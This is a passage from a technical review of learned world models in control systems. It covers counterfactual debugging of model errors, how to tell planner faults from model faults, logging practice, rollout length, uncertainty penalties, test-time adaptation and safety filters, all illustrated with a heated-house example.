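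This works well only if few steps are responsible, because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of surviving blocks. Ten responsible steps could leave 20 blocks, which form about a million possible sets, so the method would have to sample them. A house model with a slightly wrong heat-loss coefficient is even harder, because every hour adds a little to the gap and the search can't discard any blocks.

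The search also depends on errors not canceling. If one error in a block lowers the score by 3 points and another raises it by 3, the block's share can be zero, and the search would discard both. Li and colleagues suggest running a second search that ignores the sign of each effect and keeping every block that either search finds.

Their proof also requires a block's share to be close to the sum of its steps' shares. The search scores a block by its share per step, so a single responsible step is hard to detect in a block of 930. For a run as long as the Pong game, the combined error from sampling and from interactions between steps must stay below about a thousandth of the smallest share the search should find. Li and colleagues argue that interactions are usually small because the responsible steps tend to affect separate parts of the run.

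### Tests with planted errors

In most of the tests, the researchers introduced the errors deliberately. They used the unmodified simulator as the world model and an altered copy as reality.

In Pong, the recursive search found the blackouts whose removal restored the full score at every run length tested. Without the recursion, the same Shapley calculation with up to 5,000 rollouts succeeded in all ten repetitions for runs of up to 300 steps, in one of ten at 500 steps and in none beyond that. (The main text gives the loss in the longest game as six points, but an appendix gives it as three.)

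The platform game CoinRun had two kinds of planted error. In one version, coins took 10 points from the player instead of adding 10, but looked the same. In the other, gusts of wind cut some jumps short. A 1,000-step run contained ten gusts, but two of them accounted for the entire loss.

The longest test used runs of up to a million steps in a tiny grid world, with a penalty at one, two or five of those steps. The search found every penalty, using at most 16,916 rollouts.

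These are favourable conditions. The grid-world penalties subtract from the return, so they can't interact or cancel. The ten repetitions at each length reused one recorded run and varied only the sampling. In Pong, Li and colleagues also used their own method's results to set how many blackouts the competing methods had to identify, although they checked that removing that many restored the score.

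### Tests with learned models

Li and colleagues then examined two learned models, treating a simulator as reality. DIAMOND generated Pong images by gradually removing noise from a random picture, and LeWM predicted how a robot arm would handle a cube. Nobody had planted errors in these models, so the researchers had no known answer to check the rankings against. They inserted real transitions into the model's rollout, starting with the highest-ranked step, and counted how many it took before the model predicted the real outcome. For LeWM, each insertion covered a block of five actions, and each episode had ten blocks.

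| How the steps were ranked | DIAMOND, 14 rollouts | LeWM, 45 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, in the direction of the gap | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Shapley value, by size only | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| One-step error in the image | 6.0 | – |
| One-step error in the compressed state | 7.3 | 6.4 |

The headline results, 2.7 and 5.2, each come from the better of two Shapley rankings. The better one for DIAMOND was the worst of the three rankings for LeWM, so an engineer could not have known in advance which to use. Li and colleagues recommend trying both. The Shapley rankings' advantage over ranking by prediction error is also uncertain. If the rankings were equally good, a difference as large as DIAMOND's, 2.7 versus 6.0, would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and one as large as LeWM's would arise 6.5% of the time. Only the advantage over ranking by compressed-state error for DIAMOND is clearly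 larger than chance would explain.

The assumption that few steps are responsible held better for DIAMOND than for LeWM, where 27 of the 45 episodes needed at least five of the ten blocks. The evidence on whether steps cancel each other's effects is mixed. Across 48 games, DIAMOND overpredicted the score by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 after 2,000, and it never underpredicted. But a gap can be one-sided even when some steps push the other way. The two Shapley rankings would have been identical if every block had pushed in the same direction. For LeWM, they needed different numbers of insertions in 25 episodes, so some blocks must have pushed in opposite directions. Interactions between LeWM's blocks were also about as large as the shares, but the shares were still exact because the researchers tested all 1,024 possible sets of blocks.

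Prediction error can identify the wrong step as the cause of a failure. In one Pong rollout, the world model DIAMOND predicted that the ball would pass the opponent at step 66 and awarded the policy a point, but in the real game the opponent returned the ball. Inserting the real transition at any one of steps 61 to 66 restored the correct score. Ranking the steps by one-step image error put step 70 first, where the model had drawn the policy's paddle a few pixels out of place, and following that ranking took nine insertions to restore the score. One-step error is measured from a real image each time, so it misses errors that arise only after the imagined game has drifted from the real one.

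A driving example had a similar cause. A car waited at a red light in a reconstruction of a recorded drive, but in images generated by a world model called OmniDreams, the light turned green and the car drove off. Replacing one 0.8-second segment early in the drive with images from the reconstruction kept the car waiting. That segment ranked seventh of nine by prediction error, because the model kept the light red when it started from a real image. Replacing segments in order of prediction error, largest first, took six replacements to keep the car waiting. Li and colleagues chose this case by hand, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They also used a reconstruction, which is itself a model, in place of reality.

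The trouble sometimes begins before the step with the largest share. Inserting a real image into DIAMOND's rollout corrects the error at that step, but it also removes drift that built up earlier. This may be why inserting one at any of six consecutive steps could repair the Pong score. The method identifies where a correction would change the outcome, so an engineer may still have to look further back for the source of the drift.

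The analysis also takes a lot of computation. DIAMOND needed an average of 4,371 rollouts to analyse 100 steps, while a prediction-error ranking needs one model call per step. That much computation is easier to justify after a serious failure than during routine operation. Li and colleagues propose collecting more training data around the steps with the largest shares, but they have not tested this proposal. It would be more selective than retraining on whole failed episodes.

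### When the records fit more than one cause

Counterfactual debugging keeps the policy fixed and explains the difference between the model and reality. A planner can also choose badly when its model is perfect. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, separate these two sources of loss. Let $J^*$ be the best achievable return, $\hat\pi$ the policy the planner chose with its learned model, and $\pi^\circ$ the policy the same planner would have chosen with a perfect model. Then

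$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\big[J^* - J(\pi^\circ)\big]}_{\text{loss from the planner}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{effect of the model}}.$$

The model's effect can be negative, because a wrong prediction can lead a flawed planner to a good action by accident.

Zhu and colleagues prove that ordinary operating records cannot always separate the two terms. Their proof uses an artificial world with three actions. In the house, these could be leaving the heating off, using the heat pump and using the electric backup, which always works. Suppose a warm night is worth 10 points and a cold one nothing. The planner is flawed because it never evaluates the backup. The model is also wrong, because it predicts that the house will stay cold whatever the heating does. The heat pump therefore has no predicted benefit, so the planner leaves the heating off and the house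 is cold every night.

If the heat pump works, a perfect model would have led the planner to use it, and the model accounts for all 10 lost points. If the heat pump is broken, a perfect model would have made no difference, and the planner accounts for the whole loss. If the pump works on 60% of nights, the model accounts for 6 points and the planner for 4. In all three cases, the records show the same thing, that the heating was off and the house was cold. The model's predictions for the action taken are correct every night, so an alarm based on prediction errors would never go off.

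More nights of the same records don't help. Any method that relies on them has a worst-case average error of at least 5 points when it estimates the planner's share of the loss, even with full access to the model and the planner's code. Always answering "5 points" achieves that minimum. If either the model or the planner caused the whole loss, no such method can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss in identifying which one did.

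The theorem proves that such cases exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. The ambiguity comes from actions that the controller never tried. If the old thermostat had often used the heat pump on similar nights, its records could show whether the pump worked.

### What an intervention adds

In the house, running the heat pump for a few nights would provide the missing evidence. Zhu and colleagues also give a general procedure that runs three policies: the one in use, the one the planner would choose with a perfect model, and a reference policy close to the best possible. The differences between their average returns estimate the two terms in the equation.

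This can take a lot of data. If returns range from 0 to 10 points, the bound requires 958 runs of each policy to estimate the model's effect to within 1 point with 95% confidence. At one run per night, that is more than two and a half years for each policy. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer runs may be enough in practice. The need for a perfect model is a bigger obstacle, because engineers usually have one only when a simulator stands in for reality. On a real plant, testing a particular action that the controller has neglected is more practical.

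Zhu and colleagues tested targeted evidence on 400 pairs of small artificial worlds. They built the worlds in each pair to produce the same records and differ only in the effect of one untried action. Attribution was correct 50.25% of the time from the records alone and 100% of the time with targeted evidence. Because the pairs were built this way, the first figure confirms the theorem but doesn't show how accurate attribution from records is for ordinary failures.

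Instead of deciding whether the model or the planner is to blame, an operator can ask whether there is enough evidence to act on a particular prediction. *Dual-Frontier* accepts a proposed change only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0,$$

where $S$ is the predicted advantage over the current policy, $B$ a limit on the effect of model error and $\xi$ a limit on the error from using a finite number of rollouts. Suppose a new heating schedule promises 5 extra points, with $B = 2$ and $\xi = 1$. If both limits hold, the real gain is at least 2 points and the operator can accept the schedule. If it promised only 2.5 points, the operator would collect more evidence first. Over 11,520 decisions in small worlds, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%.

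A small advantage takes far more trials to detect than a large one. Suppose the current action succeeds half the time, and a new one succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time. Choosing the better action with 95% probability in either case requires at least 67 trials of the new action. If the new action's success rate is instead either 51% or 49%, the minimum is 1,657 trials.

### Six stages where a failure can start

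A failure can also start in a sensor, a heater or a log, outside both the model and the planner. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues divide the whole system into six stages. Their rule assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which something important to safety goes wrong, and treats later errors as consequences. Applied to the heated house, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Possible first fault in the house | Evidence that would reveal it |
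|---|---|---|
| Data and observations | The training data contain no severe frost, or a temperature reading is an hour old | Range of the training data, sensor timestamps |
| State and memory | The readings are right, but the model still treats the walls as cold after a day of heating | The model's state estimate for each hour |
| Dynamics and imagination | The data and state are adequate, but the model overestimates the heater's effect | Predicted and measured temperatures for the action carried out |
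| Evaluation and planning | The predictions are right, but the cost function ignores frozen pipes | Candidate plans with their predicted outcomes and costs |
| Action and control | The planner requests 3 kW, but the heater delivers 2 kW | Requested and delivered power |
| Feedback and update | The heater delivers 2 kW, but the log says 3 kW, and retraining uses that figure | Metered power, update history, earlier model versions |

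The rule sometimes places a failure at an earlier stage than one might expect. If the model underestimates heat loss at −15 °C because its training data included no nights that cold, the failure belongs to the data stage, since improving the network would not supply the missing examples.

The negative solar coefficient in the Indiana trial is harder to trace. If it arose because the house received less heat than planned, the failure started at the action stage and passed through feedback to the dynamics. If it arose because the controller's actions varied too little, the first fault was in the data. The evidence can't settle which happened, and Wang and colleagues recommend leaving the attribution unresolved in such cases.

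The rule gives the order of the faults, but an earlier fault may matter less than a later one. For example, a slightly late temperature reading could come before a badly chosen cost function and still contribute much less to a burst pipe.

### What an operator needs to record

The final outcome is rarely enough to identify the first fault. A large residual isn't enough either because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the equipment may never have carried out the planned action.

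The difference between proposed and executed actions matters especially when a safety rule can override the controller. Suppose it is 17 °C inside and 0 °C outside. The planner proposes leaving the heater off, but a safety rule runs it at 3 kW, and the house warms to 17.65 °C. If the log stores only the proposed action, the next round of training will include a false example of the house warming with the heater off. The proposed action is suitable training data only for a model of the planner and the safety rule together.

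For each decision, an operator should therefore keep:

- the sensor readings, with the times of measurement and arrival, including any readings the controller rejected and the reason;
- the model's state estimate and its prediction for the chosen action;
- the leading candidate plans, with their predicted outcomes and costs;
- the proposed action, the command sent and what the equipment actually did;
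- any intervention by a safety rule or a person, and the reason for it;
- the versions of the model, policy and cost function, the sensor configuration, and the data used in each update.

Counterfactual debugging reruns the policy and the model from recorded states, so the operator also has to save working copies of both. If the model is recurrent, the operator also has to save its internal state or the full history, because the latest reading is not enough to restart it. With a sampling planner, the operator can save the random seed and regenerate thousands of candidate plans instead of storing them all.

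Even a complete log of normal operation leaves out actions the controller never took, so an operator also needs records of deliberate tests like those run in Google's data centre.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report an experiment on infrastructure, and the six-stage scheme comes from a survey rather than a plant trial. But some infrastructure studies already have what counterfactual debugging needs. Shi and colleagues, for example, could not explain why some of their plasma policies failed, but they had the policies, the surrogates and a physics solver that could record each failed run. They could use counterfactual debugging to look for the milliseconds when the surrogate's errors mattered most.

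## What limits the damage from a wrong model?

Engineers can make a planner rely less on doubtful predictions, correct the model during use, or add safeguards that override the planner's actions. Changes to planning mainly address covariate and policy-induced shift. Dynamics shift requires new data, and safeguards can limit the harm while the system collects them. Most of the evidence comes from theorems and from simulated robots, cars and puzzles, with a few cases on real equipment.

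### Short rollouts

A policy trained on rollouts from the start of a task needs long rollouts if the task is long. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method that can use short rollouts even for long tasks. MBPO picks a recorded real state at random, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from there, and adds the result to the training data. A learned estimate, called the value, accounts for the return after step $k$.

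Their bound on a policy's real return shows what $k$ trades off. After collecting terms, it is

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2\,r_{\max}h\,\big[h\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi + k\,\varepsilon_m\big].$$

Here $J_{\text{branch}}$ is the return under these branched rollouts, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon. The policy change $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error under the new policy. Longer rollouts contain more of the new policy's behavior, so the first term shrinks, but each model step adds $\varepsilon_m$.

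Comparing $k=0$ with $k=1$ shows that the model improves the bound only if $\varepsilon_m$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.01$, the best rollout length is 16 steps for a model error of 0.002 and 7 steps for 0.005. At 0.01 or above, rollouts don't help. An earlier version of the bound assumed that the model's error always grows by twice the policy change, so using the model never improved it. Janner and colleagues justified short rollouts by measuring how much the error actually grew.

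On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MBPO worked best when the rollout length $k$ rose from 1 to 15 steps during training. Keeping $k$ at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, predicted and real returns on Hopper were highly correlated, so the policy did not appear to exploit the model.

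Short rollouts limit compounding error and the drift into unfamiliar states that it causes. They don't reduce the one-step error, so they help little after a dynamics shift, when predictions from familiar states are wrong too. They also make the policy depend more on the value estimate, and a planner without one can't account for rewards beyond the rollout. A fixed length doesn't suit every state, because the safe horizon derived earlier depends on the model's error, which varies between states. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore adjusts rollouts according to the model's uncertainty in each state.

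### Penalties for uncertainty

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a policy learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect new data to correct the model. Two methods from 2020 address this with *pessimism*, which lowers the predicted return of plans that the data don't support.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from each reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

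Let $u(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the summed difference between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones. A wrong transition can then change the later return by at most $u$ times the largest possible return. Setting $\lambda = \gamma\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ covers this loss at every step, so the penalised return never exceeds the real one. The policy that maximises the penalised return therefore has a real return at least as high as any other policy's, minus twice that other policy's total penalty. The old controller mostly visits states in the data, so its penalty should be small, and the new policy should do about as well as the old controller or better.

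The theoretical penalty is large. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 9, so an error limit of 0.1 subtracts 0.9 from the reward at each step. Engineers choose a smaller $\lambda$ by trial and error. For example, heating the house to 26 °C overnight might have a predicted return of 11 and a total uncertainty of 4, while a familiar schedule has a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 1. The planner chooses the familiar schedule if $\lambda$ is greater than one third.

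The guarantee also requires $u$ to be a true upper limit. MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. If all the networks share an error, the penalty can be small even where that error is large.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. Their detector marks a state and action as unknown unless it can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most $\alpha$. The modified model is

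$$\hat P_p(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}1 \text{ for } s'=\text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s=\text{HALT},\\ \hat P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system never leaves HALT, and every step there has a reward of $-\kappa$. With $\kappa = r_{\max}$ and a known starting state, a policy's return in this model can exceed its real return by at most $2\gamma h^2 r_{\max}\alpha$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $r_{\max}=1$, this bound is 0.18.

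A planner that avoids unknown states may reject a good policy. If the best policy enters an unknown state after $T$ steps, the loss from avoiding it can reach $2h\,r_{\max}\gamma^T$. With the same numbers, that is about 7 points if it happens after 10 steps and 0.1 if it happens after 50. MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the run at the first unknown state.

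A policy trained with pessimism can still go beyond the behavior in its data. Yu and colleagues used records of a simulated two-legged robot running to train a policy to run and jump. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO, which lacks the penalty, and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. On one Hopper dataset, however, MOPO scored 24 and MBPO 56. The approach remains in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), for example, applies MOPO's penalty when training policies for physical robots.

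Stopping a rollout can itself be a form of pessimism. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ending rollouts at uncertain states, with no further reward, is equivalent to planning with a MOReL-style halt state. But stopping may not be pessimistic when rewards are negative. In the house, every hour has a negative reward, so halting with zero reward would attract the planner to uncertain states unless the designer added a large penalty.

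### Long rollouts without a penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) dropped both the penalty and the fixed short horizon. They trained a policy to maximize its average return over rollouts from an ensemble of 100 models, with one model per rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt as it observes how the real environment responds.

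They argue that short rollouts cause a different error once the penalty is gone. The training target for the value of a state is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_j + \gamma^H \hat Q_H,$$

where $\hat r_j$ are predicted rewards and $\hat Q_H$ is the learned value at the end of the rollout. This value tends to be too high for actions outside the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it keeps 90% of its weight after 10 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. A long rollout therefore replaces an unreliable value with predicted rewards, provided the predictions hold up.

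To keep predictions from diverging, Ni and colleagues used *layer normalisation*, which rescales the features at each layer of a network so that a vector of $n$ features always has length $\sqrt n$. If the last layer has weights $W$ and predicts the change in state, one step can move the predicted state by at most $\sqrt n\,\lVert W\rVert$. Over $H$ steps, it can move at most $H$ times that distance, though it may still move in the wrong direction.

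The tests covered models trained on six datasets from simulated robots, with three kinds of recorded action sequence replayed in each. Without layer normalisation, the largest errors (the 95th percentile) exploded in 16 of the 18 combinations and the median error in 12. With it, neither exploded in any combination. The models trained on random actions show why coverage of the training data matters. Without normalisation, their median error exploded when they replayed the actions of more skilled policies, but not when they replayed random actions. A policy that improves during training could cause the same shift.

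The method still depends on an uncertainty signal, because it stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the training data. In most tasks, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile, rollouts shrank to roughly 1 to 10 steps, value estimates became far too high, and performance fell to almost zero on 16 datasets. Unlike entering the halt state, stopping a rollout carries no penalty, because the training target still includes the learned value at the point where the rollout stops.

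These results show that long rollouts can work if the model's outputs stay bounded and the rollout stops at doubtful states, but not that pessimism is unnecessary. On 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and running, the method averaged 80.1 points, where 100 is roughly expert level, and the best pessimistic method averaged 83.6. On six maze datasets, the new method scored about 29 and the best pessimistic method about 65. The new method was among the best on 5 of 7 datasets with medium-quality behavior and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with behavior of similar quality and narrow coverage.

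Records from a working thermostat or plant controller are usually narrow, so pessimism is probably the better starting point. Adding a penalty to the new method raised its score on one narrow Hopper dataset from 54 to 106, although strong penalties lowered the average score. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical. They chose some settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which an operator could not safely do on a power grid or a tokamak.

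The result doesn't contradict MBPO either. MBPO keeps collecting real data, which can correct values that are too high, while an offline method can't correct them this way. Neither long rollouts nor pessimism solves dynamics shift. If the house has changed, all 100 models can make the same outdated prediction.

### How adaptation can make a model worse

Training the model on new measurements during use can address dynamics shift, but the controller may collect data from only a narrow range of conditions.

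Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the controller holds the house at 20 °C. In the model, the house loses 5% of the temperature difference each hour and each kilowatt adds 0.5 °C. The heater then weakens, so each kilowatt adds only 0.4 °C, and holding 20 °C takes 2.5 kW instead of 2. The model now predicts a rise of 0.25 °C an hour that doesn't occur.

Gradient descent on these readings changes each coefficient in proportion to its input. The heat-loss coefficient multiplies a temperature difference of 20 °C, while the heater coefficient multiplies 2.5 kilowatts. Almost all of the correction therefore goes to the heat-loss coefficient, which rises from 5% to 6.2%, and the heater's effect stays at about 0.5 °C per kilowatt. The prediction error at 20 °C falls to zero.

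But the model is now less accurate when the heater is off. It predicts that the house will cool by 1.25 °C in an hour, when it actually cools by 1 °C, as the original model predicted. An alarm based on one-step errors would stop sounding after the update. To separate the two coefficients, the controller needs data from different heater settings.

### Prediction-only and optimistic adaptation

*Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) addresses this problem for robot planners and compares its method with AdaJEPA, the earlier method that nearly doubled success with new block shapes. After each executed action, AdaJEPA adjusts a small part of the model to reduce its one-step error on the five most recent transitions, then replans. It restores the original model after each task.

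This update cannot correct a wrong prediction about an action that the planner never takes. Vivek Borkar and Pravin Varaiya described this problem in adaptive control in 1979. Kumar and Becker proposed a remedy in 1982, which is to favour models that promise a high return as long as they also fit the data. The new method, OpTTA, applies this idea by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha_k\,\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}.$$

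The first term is the model's error on recent transitions. The second is the average predicted distance to the goal over the planner's 200 final candidate plans. The method holds these plans fixed and changes the model to reduce that distance, which makes the model's predictions more optimistic. The planner then tries a promising action, which either brings it closer to the goal or produces data that correct the model.

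The table gives success rates when each method updated only the predictor. The maze and the new colours and shapes use a model similar to LeWM, and the other rows use LeWM itself:

| Task and change | No adaptation | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, nothing changed | 80.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| PushT, degraded images | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| PushT, new colours | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
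| Pushing, new block shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Maze, changed mass or damping | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Two rooms, degraded images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |

Across eight shifted settings, including these five, OpTTA raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points and AdaJEPA by 6.9. Some of the gain probably comes from correcting ordinary model errors, because both methods also helped on PushT without any shift. Both made results worse in the two-room task, and Mete and colleagues have not explained why.

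The diagnostics support the argument about untried actions. OpTTA did not consistently fit the executed transitions better than AdaJEPA, but on the arm-reaching task its model was more accurate along a successful path that the arm had never taken. On PushT, the two methods were about equally accurate on such a path.

Optimism here is the reverse of MOPO's penalty, and the right choice between them depends on how much harm a failed attempt could do. The simulated robot can push a block the wrong way and try again, with up to 30 rounds of planning, but a grid operator can't test an optimistic prediction by overloading a line. Optimistic adaptation on real equipment therefore needs safeguards that don't depend on the adapted model.

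Adaptation also takes computing time. With LeWM, each round of planning took 118 milliseconds without adaptation, 141 with AdaJEPA and 163 with OpTTA. With the larger DINO-WM, OpTTA increased the time from about 3.0 to 5.2 seconds.

### Updating the part that is wrong

When a system has a trained policy as well as a model, either may be unsuited to a new task. *AdaWM* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates which of the two contributes more to the loss of performance and updates only that one. It updates the model by adjusting a small set of added parameters, and the policy by treating it as a weighted mixture of smaller policies and changing only the mixture weights.

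In one experiment, a simulated car that had learned to turn right at a crossroads had to turn left instead. Performance fell at first under every update strategy. It recovered fastest with updates to the model alone, because approaching vehicles now had different positions and timing relative to the car. Updating only the policy, or alternating between the two, was slower. The change is probably covariate shift, since the cars still follow the same physics.

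One example can't show how often the model is the main problem. AdaWM also learns by driving in the new task, which may be unsafe in the real world.

### Repair from judgements of realism

When nobody can collect more data in the region where a model is wrong, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to compare pairs of imagined rollouts and choose the more realistic one. The question must be about realism, because a person asked which rollout does the task better might prefer one in which the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall.

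For a rollout $\sigma$, let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to its transitions. The method treats the probability that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ as

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}.$$

If the log probabilities differ by 2, this gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the preferred rollouts more probable. RENEW starts more rollouts from states where an ensemble's predictions differ, so that people spend less time on predictions that are already right.

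With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correct transitions in 10×10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. Choosing the starting states uniformly raised it only to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, uniform selection increased the original model's error from 0.038 to 0.043 after 100,000 comparisons, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that updates based on inaccurate imagined transitions can overwrite correct knowledge.

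In the experiments, a program that knew the true transitions judged the comparisons in place of humans. The experiments measured the model's errors and uncertainty, but not whether a planner would stop exploiting those errors. Each comparison carries little information, and a model learned from scratch needed about a million of them to match one learned from roughly 1,000 recorded transitions.

RENEW targets obvious errors such as walking through walls. An engineer could reject a rollout in which sunshine cools the house, but could not judge by eye whether the indoor-outdoor temperature difference shrinks by 5% or 6% per hour. Human judgement also helps little with dynamics shift if people don't yet know that the equipment has changed.

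### Checks, filters and fallback

Safeguards around the model can limit harm from any kind of shift, but only if they use information that doesn't share the model's errors.

A *constraint check* compares a proposed command with a known limit. In the Indiana house, a rule blocked any setpoint below 17 °C, and projection served a similar purpose in power dispatch. The engineer has to supply the limits and the current condition of the equipment. Checking a command takes little computation, but it doesn't guarantee the result, since a setpoint of 17 °C won't keep the house at that temperature if the heater is broken.

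A safety filter, like the one for the tomato-throwing robot, checks the possible result of an action instead of the command itself. In the house, it could require that

$$T - a_{\max}(T-T_{\text{out}}) + b_{\min}u \ge 17,$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the highest plausible rate of heat loss and $b_{\min}$ the smallest plausible effect of a kilowatt. Suppose these are 6% and 0.4 °C. At 18 °C inside and −10 °C outside, leaving the heater off could let the house fall to 16.3 °C, so the filter raises the power to 1.7 kW. With the model's own estimates of 5% and 0.5 °C, 0.8 kW would have been enough. The extra 0.9 kW is the cost of the safety margin.

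The filter needs worst-case values, which have to come from tests, equipment specifications or known physics because the learned model provides only best estimates. The filter must also ensure that a safe action will exist in the next hour. Under these worst-case values, a 6 kW heater is guaranteed to keep the house at 17 °C only down to −23 °C outside, so the filter would have to preheat the house before a colder night.

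*Fallback* hands control to a conventional controller. It requires a reliable alarm, a backup that works from the present state and enough time for it to act. The handover must also be smooth. A PID controller, for example, stores past errors, and old values could make its output jump. The disruptions on the HL-3 tokamak showed that a familiar controller is not necessarily safe. If both controllers use the same faulty sensor, switching won't help.

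Switching to the fallback controller after a false alarm reduces performance. The designer also needs a rule for when to return control to the model, such as after several days of normal prediction errors, to prevent rapid switching between the two.

### Responding to an alarm in the heated house

Suppose the cumulative alarm goes off at two in the morning, when it is −10 °C outside. An hour earlier, the house was at 19 °C and the controller requested 3 kW. The model predicted 19.05 °C, but the thermometer reads 18.75 °C, and the errors over the previous few hours were similar.

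The most urgent question is whether the house can stay above 17 °C. Even with the filter's worst-case values, full power would warm it to about 19.4 °C in the next hour, so there is time to investigate. If full power might not keep it above 17 °C, or if a second thermometer disagreed with the first, the controller should hand over to an ordinary thermostat with its own sensor and alert the owner.

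Meanwhile, the controller can shorten its horizon, a quick change that is easy to reverse. Suppose the owner accepts a planning error of up to 1 °C. With $L=0.95$, the bound derived earlier allows a horizon of 13 hours if the one-hour error is 0.1 °C, but only 3 hours if it is 0.3 °C. Until the cause is clear, the controller cannot store cheap heat more than three hours ahead.

The readings could mean either that the heater delivers only 80% of the requested power or that heat loss has risen from 5% to about 6%. More hours at 3 kW would barely distinguish the two, and adapting the model to those hours could change the wrong coefficient. An hour at 6 kW is more informative because the house should reach about 19.7 °C if the heater is weak and 20.0 °C if heat loss has increased. With a normal prediction error of 0.1 °C, choosing the closer value would be wrong about 6% of the time, so the controller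 should repeat the test or check a power meter.

If heat loss has increased, the controller should adapt only the heat-loss coefficient. The training records stop at −5 °C, so it should keep the old value for milder weather until it has new readings from a mild day. If the heater is weak, the controller should correct the heater's effect, keep the heat-loss coefficient unchanged and flag the heater for repair. In either case, it can lengthen the horizon again once the errors have stayed normal for several days.

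If the house reaches only 19.0 °C, neither explanation fits, so there is no good basis for adapting the model. The thermostat should take over control of the heater until someone finds the fault, while the model only makes predictions.
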